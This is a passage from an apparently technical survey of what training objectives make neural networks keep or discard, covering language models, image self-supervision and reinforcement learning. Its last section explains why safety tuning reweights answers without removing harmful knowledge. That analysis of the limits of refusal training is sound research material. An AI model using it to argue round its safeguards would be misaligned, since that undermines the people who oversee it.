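*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) suggested that an Othello model might group boards by their legal next moves rather than their actual positions. The probe results support a weaker version of this idea. Squares that don't affect the next move are harder to decode, but can still be decoded above chance.

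Later predictions matter for language too. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradients from those predictions in small models trained on children's stories, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well as before, so those features evidently develop from the next prediction alone.

### Recovering 512 tokens from one vector

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) measured how much of a text remains in the last layer's vector for its last token. Badger trained encoders on different objectives, froze them, and trained a new decoder to reconstruct all 512 input tokens from that vector. The texts came from a large collection of educational web pages. He tested transformers and *masked mixers*, which replace attention with fixed patterns of weights between positions.

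| Encoder's training | Tokens recovered, transformer | Tokens recovered, masked mixer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.67% | 4.67% |
| Next-token prediction | 5.01% | 5.48% |
| Next-token prediction, then retrieval | 5.29% | 5.45% |
| Reconstruction (autoencoder) | 33.5% | 77.0% |
| Reconstruction, then retrieval | not tested | 5.46% |

Next-token training raised the transformer's score by only about a third of a percentage point. Retrieval training, which teaches a network to match related texts, used the InfoNCE loss that SimCLR uses for images. It reduced the masked mixer's recovery from 77.0% to 5.46%, so changing the objective can make information inaccessible even after a network has learned to store it.

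The mixers' vectors had 1,024 numbers and the transformers' had 512, so the two columns aren't a fair comparison of architectures. The scores are also lower bounds. When Badger trained encoder and decoder together, the transformer recovered 43.3% of tokens and the mixer 91.8%. On 256-token texts, the transformer recovered 95.4% and the mixer 99.6%.

Larger models did little better. Badger trained decoders for BERT large and for two next-token models with far more training than his own:

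| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion weights | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

Recovery was better on less varied text. On mathematical web pages, the decoder for BERT recovered 72.3% of 16-token texts and 9.6% of 512-token texts.

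These results don't contradict the theorem that different prompts almost surely produce different states, because Badger's decoders had only one vector and a limited training budget. He accepts that practically every text in a dataset gets its own vector, and tests whether a decoder can learn to reverse the mapping with about 24 hours of training on an H100 GPU. Autoencoders of the same size did much better, so lack of space in the vector can't explain the failure. After next-token training, decoders of this kind can't recover most of the wording from the last vector.

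One would also expect the last vector to contain the least information about the text. A transformer keeps its internal states for every earlier token while it processes a text, and attention can access them at each step. A name from the first paragraph can therefore remain in the states computed there for use in a later prediction. Badger's measurement shows that one vector is a poor substitute for the text, but the model as a whole may not have lost 95% of the words.

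Badger also built models whose decoder received only one vector for each earlier block of 256 tokens, so it couldn't attend to the earlier tokens themselves. Next-token training still produced vectors with little information, so attention can't be the full explanation. Presumably the exact wording of distant text helps prediction too rarely to affect the loss much.

Adding a second training objective, copying earlier text, raised copying accuracy from 43.7% to 86.1% and lowered next-token accuracy only from 43.2% to 42.1%. The 43.7% reflects almost no memory of the earlier text, because a model can get about that share of copied tokens right just by predicting likely text.

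### Neural collapse when the next word is uncertain

Next-token prediction is formally a classification task, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, asked whether it leads to neural collapse, as training image classifiers does. Language modeling doesn't meet the usual conditions for neural collapse, because there are far more classes than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and training normally stops long before the error reaches zero. The same context can also have different continuations. In their dataset of children's stories, a comma follows "Once upon a time" in only about three quarters of cases.

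This ambiguity makes complete collapse undesirable. Suppose that a comma follows one context 75% of the time and another, equally common context 99% of the time. If both contexts had the same representation, the best single prediction would be 87%, and the average loss from predicting whether a comma comes next would rise from 0.45 to 0.56 bits. A good language model therefore has to separate many contexts with the same next token. It can merge contexts safely only when they give future tokens the same probabilities.

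Wu and Papyan trained models with between 3.4 million and 205 million weights on a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. They grouped the last layer's representations by the token that actually came next, and found that larger models and longer training produced some parts of neural collapse:

| Property in image classifiers | What happened in language models |
|---|---|
| Representations in a class converge to their average | They became more tightly grouped relative to the distances between classes, especially in wider models |
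| Class averages are equally far apart | This was impossible with so many classes, but the averages spread more evenly over a sphere |
| The readout's weights line up with the class averages | This did not develop consistently, although the degree of alignment became more similar across classes |
| The nearest class average gives the same answer as the readout | The two agreed more often |

The second row follows from geometry, because a representation of 1,024 numbers, the largest in the study, can hold at most 1,025 points that are all equally far apart.

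Models with more of these properties also tended to predict new text better. Model size could explain this, so Wu and Papyan compared 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data. How evenly the averages spread and how often the two classifiers agreed each accounted for about 49% of the variation in loss on new text, while tighter grouping accounted for 19%. All 21 models were small, and these correlations don't show that collapse improves prediction.

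### Examples in the prompt

The prompt, as well as training, affects which information a language model's activations emphasise. For example, a prompt with a person's name followed by "label:" doesn't make clear whether the answer should be the person's job or sex. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt resolves this without changing any weights. In *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that the examples work partly by suppressing information about the alternatives.

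On prompts without examples, models almost never gave an answer in the expected form. Cho and colleagues inserted a trained filter into one layer that let through only a few directions at the last token. Filters that kept as few as two of the layer's 2,048 dimensions raised accuracy substantially, and one filter for judging film reviews reached 88% accuracy.

The filter had two parts, one that selected directions and one that mapped them back into the layer. Retraining only the second part switched the answers from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B", with 84% accuracy. Some of the filter's benefit therefore came from steering the model towards the right answer words rather than from removing information.

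They then measured ordinary prompts without the filter. As they added examples, the later layers' representations of different queries varied less in directions irrelevant to the task, and a single direction eventually held about 60% of the variance. The share of variance in the directions the filter had picked out also rose, closely following accuracy.

Cho and colleagues then switched off the attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that contributed most to this effect. The table shows the average accuracy of a Llama model with one billion weights on six classification tasks, with eight examples in each prompt.

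| Examples in the prompt | All heads on | Selected heads off | Same number of random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 71.0% | 55.0% | 67.3% |
| None with the correct label | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |

This is good evidence that the heads matter, especially when the model can't copy the right label from an example. In one of the other models, an instruction-tuned Qwen, switching them off did more harm than switching off random heads only when the correct label was missing from the examples.

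Written instructions also improved accuracy, but they barely changed the pattern of variance from that of prompts with no instructions or examples. A model can evidently find the right task without this compression. Compression also didn't help when each input had its own answer. No filter helped with naming capitals, where the answer identifies the country, but a filter did help with naming people's professions, since many people share one.

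The study calls the process "removal", but "attenuation" is a safer term because the variance measurements show only that irrelevant directions became relatively weaker at the last token. The earlier tokens are still in the prompt, and the model could use the same information for a different task in the next prompt.

### Reconstructing pixels or predicting representations

A network that learns from images can reconstruct missing or altered pixels, or it can predict the representation of another view of the same image, as the matching methods described earlier do. Pixel reconstruction rewards the network for restoring whatever makes the pixels vary, including the background. Predicting representations lets the network leave out anything it can't predict from one view to the other.

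Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solve both problems exactly for linear networks. If v is the variance of a feature and a is the random variance that the alterations add to it, their solutions rank independent features by these scores:

reconstruction: v² / (v + a)

representation: v / (v + a)

The first score measures how much pixel variance the network can restore by using the feature. The second measures what fraction of the feature stays the same between views, so it doesn't depend on the feature's overall size. Suppose the network has room for one feature and must choose between the object and the background:

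| Feature | v | a | Reconstruction score | Representation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weak background, unaltered | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Strong background, altered | 10 | 10 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Strong background, altered much more | 10 | 150 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

When the background is weak, reconstruction keeps the object, while prediction in representation space keeps the background because it never changes between views. When the background is strong, moderate alterations are enough to make prediction in representation space drop it, but reconstruction needs very large ones. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when irrelevant variation is small and nobody knows which alterations to use. They prefer prediction in representation space when irrelevant variation is large, as it often is in photographs.

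They also tested deep networks on corrupted ImageNet pictures from 100 classes. MAE (masked autoencoder) learns by reconstructing hidden patches of a picture, while DINO and BYOL learn by comparing representations. The table gives the accuracy of linear readouts at the mildest and most severe levels of corruption.

| Method | Pixelation | Random noise | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% |
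| DINO | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% |
| BYOL | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% |

MAE lost about a quarter of its accuracy on average, roughly twice as much as DINO and BYOL. The comparison with DINO is more informative because MAE and DINO both used image transformers, while BYOL used a different type of network.

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) examines why reconstruction does worse at recognition. Balestriero and LeCun split small photographs into components, ordered by how much of the variation between pixels each explained. A classifier reached 45% accuracy when trained on the top components, which explained 90% of the variance, and 55% when trained on the bottom components, which explained only 20%. Autoencoders learned the top components first and those most useful for recognition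 last. A network can therefore produce good reconstructions well before it has learned much that helps identify the object.

Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of how useful the features are. Balestriero and LeCun found that accuracy on ten ImageNet classes could range from 50% to almost 90% for the same error. They also proved that hiding parts of the picture can improve the features, while adding ordinary random noise can't. Masked autoencoders are trained with patches hidden, but a linear readout from one still reaches only about 70% on ImageNet, compared with 84% when the whole network is trained further on the labels. The initial training evidently gave the network a good starting point for recognition, but a linear readout couldn't make full use of it.

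*LeJEPA* (2025) points out that predicting representations still requires choosing views that share the relevant content and preventing the network from giving every picture the same representation.

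## Reinforcement learning: what value and policy objectives keep

A network trained to choose actions tends to give similar representations to situations that call for the same action, while a network trained to predict future reward tends to group situations that play equivalent roles in the task. Two networks can therefore perform a task equally well but represent it differently. Neither kind of training reliably removes all other information. Studies find that a good deal of it remains, and adding a second training objective can increase or decrease the amount.

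### States, actions, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, the program that acts is called the *agent*. At each step its environment is in some *state*, such as the arrangement of pieces in a game. The agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the *return* from step t as

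G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state under a given policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the average return after taking action a in that state and then following the policy.

Value-based methods train a network to estimate the value of each action and then take the action with the highest value. The best-known example is DQN (deep Q-network). Policy-based methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) does this with an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates state values. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely.

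*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how much value and policy objectives can differ. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for a right decision than for a wrong one, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

| What the network outputs | What it must distinguish | What it can ignore |
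|---|---|---|
| The best action | Defective parts from sound ones | How many parts are left |
| The state's value under the best policy | How many parts are left | Whether this part is defective |
| The value of each action | Both | The order of the remaining parts |
| The next state and reward | Both, and which part comes next | Anything that affects neither |

If each right decision earns 1 point and there is no discounting, an agent that never makes mistakes has an expected return of 3 points when three parts are left, whether or not the current part is defective. A representation that contains only this number is all the critic needs, but it is useless to the actor, which has to know whether the current part is defective.

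### States that a task makes equivalent

Researchers have two main definitions of when a task allows a network to treat two states as one. Under *bisimulation*, states s and t are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent states:

r(s, a) = r(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

for every action a and every group C. Two views of the same game position with different wallpaper behind them are bisimilar, provided that the wallpaper affects nothing.

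An *MDP homomorphism* also allows the actions to change names. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the mathematical description of such a task.) A transformation g, such as a reflection, maps each state s to g·s and each action a to g·a. It is a symmetry of the task if

P(s′ | s, a) = P(g·s′ | g·s, g·a) and r(s, a) = r(g·s, g·a)

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, illustrate the difference with a grid of two by two squares. Let the agent start at the bottom left and earn 1 point for reaching the top right, where the episode ends. Walking into a wall leaves it where it is. If γ is 0.9 and the agent acts as well as possible after its first move, the values are:

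| Square | State value | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Top left | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The top-left and bottom-right squares are not bisimilar, because moving right earns a point from one and nothing from the other. But reflecting the grid across the diagonal from start to goal swaps the two squares, along with up and right, and down and left. With the actions renamed to match, every reward and move is the same, so the two squares merge into one abstract state, "one step from the goal". An agent then has to learn six action values instead of the 12 in the table.

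A network that outputs only the state value can give these two squares the same representation. A network that outputs only the best action has to distinguish them, because the agent must go right from the top-left square and up from the other, but it could give the top-left square the same representation as the start, where going right is also a best move. A DQN outputs all four action values, so it must represent all three squares differently, even though the rows for the two mirrored squares contain the same four numbers in a different order.

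### Two networks in one maze

Halvagal and colleagues tested which of these groupings real networks learn. They copied a maze from a mouse experiment and gave the networks pictures of it from above. Reaching the goal takes six left-or-right decisions. They trained one network with DQN and another with PPO until both solved the maze consistently. Both networks had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, and they differed only in their readouts. PPO's actor and critic shared all the layers before the readouts.

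They then recorded each layer's representation of every position, subtracted the average representation and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of positions. In the DQN network, positions that were equivalent under the maze's symmetry had similar representations, but positions that only shared a best action did not. The PPO network showed the reverse. Its critic also estimated values less accurately than DQN did, which suggests that the actor's gradient had dominated the shared layers.

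The two groupings overlap little. Only 2.4% of position pairs are equivalent under the symmetry, while 30% share a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action, so a network that groups by symmetry will also show some similarity by action. But only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric, so grouping by symmetry can't explain PPO's pattern.

DQN and PPO also differ in where their data comes from. DQN learns from a store of past experience, while PPO learns from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of the data source from that of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with SARSA, which estimates action values, as DQN does, but learns from its current policy's experience, as PPO does. They used a smaller maze with random starting positions, retrained DQN and PPO on it, and gave SARSA extra reward for getting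 closer to the goal because it otherwise learned too slowly. SARSA grouped positions by symmetry, like DQN. This is good evidence that the objective matters more than the data source, although it comes from one maze and the extra reward was another difference.

The pattern was weaker in two other games. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, both networks gave similar representations to states in which they chose the same action, but only DQN gave similar representations to mirror images. In Pong, DQN's representations of mirrored screens were only slightly more similar than those of random pairs. PPO's grouping by action appeared only in the later layers. Neither game has a known exact reduction, so mirror images stood in for the full set of equivalent states.

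### Moving to another game

If DQN's representations reflect a game's symmetry, they might help with another symmetrical game. Halvagal and colleagues trained networks on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the readout and trained them on a second game. The table compares their final scores with those of networks trained only on the second game, averaged over three runs.

| Second game | First game | DQN: without → with first game | PPO: without → with first game |
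|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

DQN gained in five of the six cases and PPO in one, but most of DQN's gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers attribute DQN's one large loss to the change in symmetry, because Space Invaders is symmetrical from left to right and Pong from top to bottom. But the symmetry also changes between Pong and Breakout, where DQN gained slightly in both directions. The researchers acknowledge that the results show only a correlation, and that a causal test would have to make PPO learn the symmetry and see whether its transfer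 improved.

### Similar representations can still be distinguishable

Cosine similarity measures how a network arranges states, and a probe may still be able to tell apart two states that score as very similar. For instance, the vectors for the red and blue squares with the faint colour number pointed in almost the same direction but were perfectly separable.

In the maze, 62% of symmetric pairs share a best action. For the other 38%, a DQN that chooses correctly in both positions must represent them differently, so its high similarity for these pairs can't mean that it has discarded which position it is in. PPO's low similarity for symmetric pairs doesn't mean that it has lost the information about value either, because its critic uses the same layers. The experiment measures which differences are large, and other measurements are needed to determine what information the networks have discarded.

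Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and estimated how much information the agents' representations contained about which of the 200 training levels they were in. An agent that plays by general rules has little use for this information. When PPO used separate networks for the actor and critic, the actor's representation kept 52% of the level information available in the observations and the critic's kept 88%. When the two shared one network, its representation kept 65%.

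The critic benefits from keeping more, because future reward depends on what comes later in the level. Even an ideal actor would keep some, because if one assembly line has many more defective parts than another, the sequence of "accept" and "reject" states alone reveals something about which line it is. The percentages are rough. The estimate relies on distances between neighbouring representations, so it may miss small but readable differences. It also sometimes underestimates what the observations contain, which makes the fraction kept look too high.

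Information about the level can make an agent memorise instead of learning general rules. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between average returns on the training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² I(Z_A;L) / |L|)

where Z_A is the actor's representation, L the identity of the level, |L| the number of training levels and D a constant that limits the size of the returns. Cutting the information to a quarter halves this limit. But the limit doesn't determine actual performance. A variant of PPO called PPG, which periodically trains the actor's network to predict values as well, kept 75% of the level information and still did better than PPO. The researchers attribute this to its much larger and more varied batches, which favour information about value that holds across levels.

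### Adding a second objective

An *auxiliary loss* is an extra quantity that training minimises alongside the main objective. Garcin and colleagues added several to PPO's actor and measured what fraction of the available information its representation kept:

| Added to the actor | State value | Identity of the level | Action taken between two observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 52% | 100% |
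| MICo (distances should match differences in reward and future) | 99% | 85% | 88% |
| Predicting how the game changes | 63% | 61% | 100% |
| Predicting how much better an action is than average | 97% | 53% | 100% |
| Altered copies of the images | 89% | 54% | 100% |

MICo made the actor's representation more like a critic's and generally made the agents play worse. Altering the images improved scores on both training and new levels but hardly changed any of these fractions, so the amount of leftover information predicts poorly how well an agent plays.

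A loss on the critic can affect the actor even when the two share no weights, because the critic's estimates influence which actions the actor learns to prefer, and those actions determine what the agent sees next. With the MICo loss added to the critic, the agent usually collected observations that contained more information about value. The actor's representation then contained more of this information too, although the actor did not extract a clearly larger fraction of what the observations contained.

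### Distracting backgrounds

Another way to look for leftover information is to put some there. Researchers often take a simulated robot, replace the background with an unrelated picture or video, and test whether the agent learns to ignore it. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, describe such a task by splitting the state into a relevant part s and a distraction ξ that changes by itself:

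P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) P(ξ′ | ξ)

The reward depends only on s and a, so two observations with the same s and different backgrounds are bisimilar. Several methods try to exploit this by training the distances between representations to match a *bisimulation metric*, which measures how much two states differ in reward and in what follows. The exact metric is zero for these two observations, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would discard the background.

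Luo and colleagues compared five methods of this kind with simpler ones in 370 combinations of task and noise, and scored how well each network filtered out the noise. Two simple methods did surprisingly well: SAC (soft actor-critic), which had no extra loss, and DeepMDP, which also predicts the reward and its own next representation. Training the representation on the metric loss alone brought only a marginal benefit. The best method on tasks without images owed much of its success to self-prediction and to normalising its representations. The proof about exact metrics is therefore a poor guide to what a network learns from an estimated one.

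Greyscale background videos, a common test in earlier work, added little difficulty, while random noise in every pixel remained hard. So good scores with greyscale videos are weak evidence that a method can remove distractions in general.

Training a network to predict the next video frame can encourage it to keep the background, because the background of one frame helps to predict the next. In *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead train the representation to predict the rewards that will follow a fixed list of actions. The background does not affect those rewards. If the agent chose its actions as it went along, the background could influence its choices and therefore the rewards. The method improved scores on robot tasks with backgrounds that the agent had not seen in training.

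### Keeping enough to act well

A representation can also discard information the agent needs. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines a representation as sufficient for the best policy if it never merges two states that require different actions. A stricter condition in the paper is that the representation never merges states with different action values. An agent may be unable to learn the best policy from a representation that meets only the first condition, even though the representation can express that policy.

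They compared three objectives that don't use reward, where Z_t is the representation at step t and A_t the action:

- Forward information, I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), rewards keeping whatever helps to predict the next representation from the current one and the action.
- State-only information, I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t), leaves the action out.
- Inverse information, I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t), rewards keeping whatever reveals which action the agent took.

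Only the forward objective guarantees enough information for every reward that depends on the state. The researchers tested all three objectives on a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained representations on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, then trained agents and decoders on them. The inverse objective lost the fruit's exact position, which reveals nothing about the agent's actions because the agent doesn't control it. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch fruit. A single action set the gripper's position, so under random play its current position didn't help to predict the next one. A decoder given the state-only representation did no better than chance at telling whether the gripper was open. The forward representation kept both the fruit's position and the gripper's.

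Rakelly and colleagues added a penalty on information to produce this loss with the inverse objective, because a network can score perfectly on that objective and still keep the whole image. They made the penalty as strong as they could without worsening the prediction of actions. The network trained on the state-only objective lost the gripper without such a penalty.

One-step inverse information is also short-sighted. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* that it captures a wall only when the agent is about to hit it, since a distant wall doesn't change what the next action does. Their remedy borrows the recursive part of bisimulation, so that two states also count as different if the same actions lead to states that count as different.

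The forward objective has the opposite weakness, because it encourages the network to keep everything that is predictable. The network can drop coloured circles that appear at random in every frame, but not circles that bounce around the screen. The objective still worked in the fruit game with bouncing circles, though Rakelly and colleagues warn that a more complex background could crowd out the fruit in a small network. The guarantee also fails if the reward depends on the action. Suppose a coin lands at random before each step and the agent earns a point for naming the side. The coin has no effect on the next state, so the forward objective doesn't require the network to keep it, even though the side it lands on is all the agent needs to know.

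### Models that only have to get the values right

Some agents learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. The usual way is to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model used only to calculate values needs less. They start from the *Bellman update*, which estimates a state's value by looking one step ahead:

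T_π v(s) = average of r(s, A) + γv(S′)

where π is the policy, A the action it chooses, S′ the next state and v any function that assigns a number to each state. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if it gives the same updates for all of them.

Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and each room is worth 5 points. A model in which the door always leads to the red room gives the same value update as an accurate model, so it can discard the room's colour without making planning worse. The two models are no longer equivalent if the set of value functions also includes one that gives the rooms different values, perhaps because a new task rewards blue.

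Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models can only shrink as policies and functions are added, until only the true model is left. With S states, A actions and a known reward, the model's transition probabilities have (S − 1)SA degrees of freedom. With m independent policies and k independent functions, at most S(SA − mk) remain. A task with four states and four actions therefore starts with 48 degrees of freedom. At most 32 remain with four policies and two functions, and none with four policies and four functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also notes that such models can leave out aspects of the environment irrelevant to the task.

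MuZero, an agent that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, applies the idea. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), it turns the observations so far into a hidden state s⁰ and then calculates, for each imagined action aᵏ,

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

where r is the predicted reward, p the policy and v the value. No part of this reconstructs the screen or the board. The hidden state must therefore carry what these three predictions need, and the rest may stay or go.

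MuZero's model can leave out information that matters later. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model generalises poorly to policies it did not encounter in training, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. This fits Grimm and colleagues' result, since a model that is right for a few policies can be wrong for others. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours actions to which its policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those.

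An auxiliary loss can make the model keep more information. EfficientZero, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as an extension of MuZero, adds to its loss the squared difference between the model's predicted next hidden state and the one computed from the actual next observation. This provides feedback at every step, even when the reward is always zero. As in methods that match two views of a picture, something else has to keep the representations distinct. Here, the model's other predictions do this.

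### When reward is rare

Many tasks give no reward until the agent succeeds, and a beginner may almost never succeed. PPO's losses show what happens to the representation in the meantime. The actor's gradient is proportional to the *advantage*, which for a single step is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If no reward arrives, the critic soon learns to output zero everywhere. The advantage is then zero for every action, and so is the reward-based part of the gradient. PPO usually includes a small bonus for keeping the policy random, but a network can maximize it by giving all actions equal probability, which requires no information about the state. The critic's output can also fall to zero through changes in its readout alone. Only weight decay and these early adjustments move the earlier layers away from their starting weights.

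This is deduced from the loss functions rather than measured, but other results are consistent with it. Luo and colleagues say that learning representations from reward alone is difficult in complex tasks. In Rakelly and colleagues' fruit game with coloured circles, agents that learned from images and reward alone did poorly, while agents that started from the forward representation learned to play.

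If every reward so far is zero, a bisimulation metric is zero for every pair of states, because no two states differ in their immediate or later rewards. A network trained to match the metric would move the representations of all states toward a single point, erasing the differences between them. PPO without reward instead leaves the representation as the starting weights produced it. A random network therefore keeps a rough copy of the input, and a pretrained language model keeps everything it learned from text.

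## What safety tuning leaves in a language model

Safety tuning teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but its usual objectives score only the model's answers, not what it knows. Researchers who compared models before and after tuning found factual knowledge in nearly the same places, while the internal direction linked to refusal had changed a great deal. Tuning can also damage knowledge, especially when a model learns to imitate answers from another source, but the damage isn't specific to harmful knowledge.

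### Imitating refusals and learning from preferences

Developers start with a *base model*, which has learned only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual stages that follow.

The first is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model trains on example answers with the same kind of loss as before:

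L = −ln π(y|x)

where x is the request, y the example answer and π(y|x) the probability that the model gives that answer. If the examples include refusals of harmful requests, training makes refusals more likely. All other answers to those requests become less likely in total, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to score them. It assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

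1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. A difference of one point means that 73% of comparisons favour the better answer, and three points mean 95%.

Reinforcement learning then raises the model's average score, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

The *KL divergence* in the second term is the average of ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best model would give only the highest-scoring answers, and its writing would lose its variety.

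### The optimum of the penalised objective

If the model could take on any set of probabilities, the best one would be

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Substituting this for the reward in J makes π₀ cancel out:

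J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so J is highest there.

Tuning therefore reweights the answers that the starting model could already give. Suppose a refusal scores 10 points higher than a harmful answer. At β = 1, tuning makes the harmful answer about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely relative to the refusal. The table shows the effect if these are the only two possible answers.

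| β | Harmful answer, if it started at 50% | Harmful answer, if it started at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045% | 0.45% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 40% |
| 5 | 12% | 93% |

The harmful answer never becomes impossible, as long as its score is finite and the starting model gave it some probability.

The formula has no term for stored knowledge, and two answers with the same score keep their original ratio. If the reward model scores a correct and an incorrect recipe for a poison equally badly, a model that matched the formula exactly would still have to tell them apart. But the incentive to do so is tiny, because the KL divergence weights each answer by its probability and both recipes are now improbable. On harmful requests, then, the objective barely depends on whether the knowledge survives. Harmless requests, such as a medical student's question about how the poison acts, can depend on the same knowledge.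 If the tuning data include such questions, the KL penalty discourages the model from losing that knowledge.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. The rearranged formula expresses the reward through the probabilities of two language models, and Z(x) cancels when one compares two answers to the same request. Rafailov and colleagues can therefore train directly on the pairs:

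L = −ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The number in the outer brackets is the gap between the two answers' implied rewards. The gradient is proportional to σ of minus this gap, which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.007 once the gap reaches 5. By then a pair has almost no further effect on the weights, even if the model could still write the rejected answer.

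### Early and late tokens

The gradient may also affect only part of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses SFT and DPO starting from a base model and concludes that the gradient concentrates on the first few tokens. Once an answer has begun with an apology and "I can't", even a base model can predict that a refusal will follow, so the later tokens leave little error to correct and training barely changes the model's predictions for them.

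This depends on the training method. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about the safety of a request and measured the KL divergence from the base model at each token. The divergence stayed high throughout the answer on safety data and was very low on general data. However, both studies concern token probabilities, and a model can change every word of its answer without losing the knowledge behind the old answer.

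### Facts, truth and refusal inside the model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for where models hold factual knowledge. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked models to label each one true or false. While a model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal state at one layer and one token with the state from the true statement. If the answer moved towards "true", that location carried some of the relevant knowledge. They repeated this at every layer and token to map where the model holds the fact.

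For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of the base model and the fully tuned model had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The maps are coarse because the researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest. Single locations differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overall pattern was clearly the same before and after tuning, both for this model and for Mistral 7B.

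The *truthfulness direction*, the difference between the average states for true and false statements, was very similar before and after tuning. A probe based on the base model's direction classified the tuned model's states about as accurately as the tuned model's own probe, with differences of less than four percentage points.

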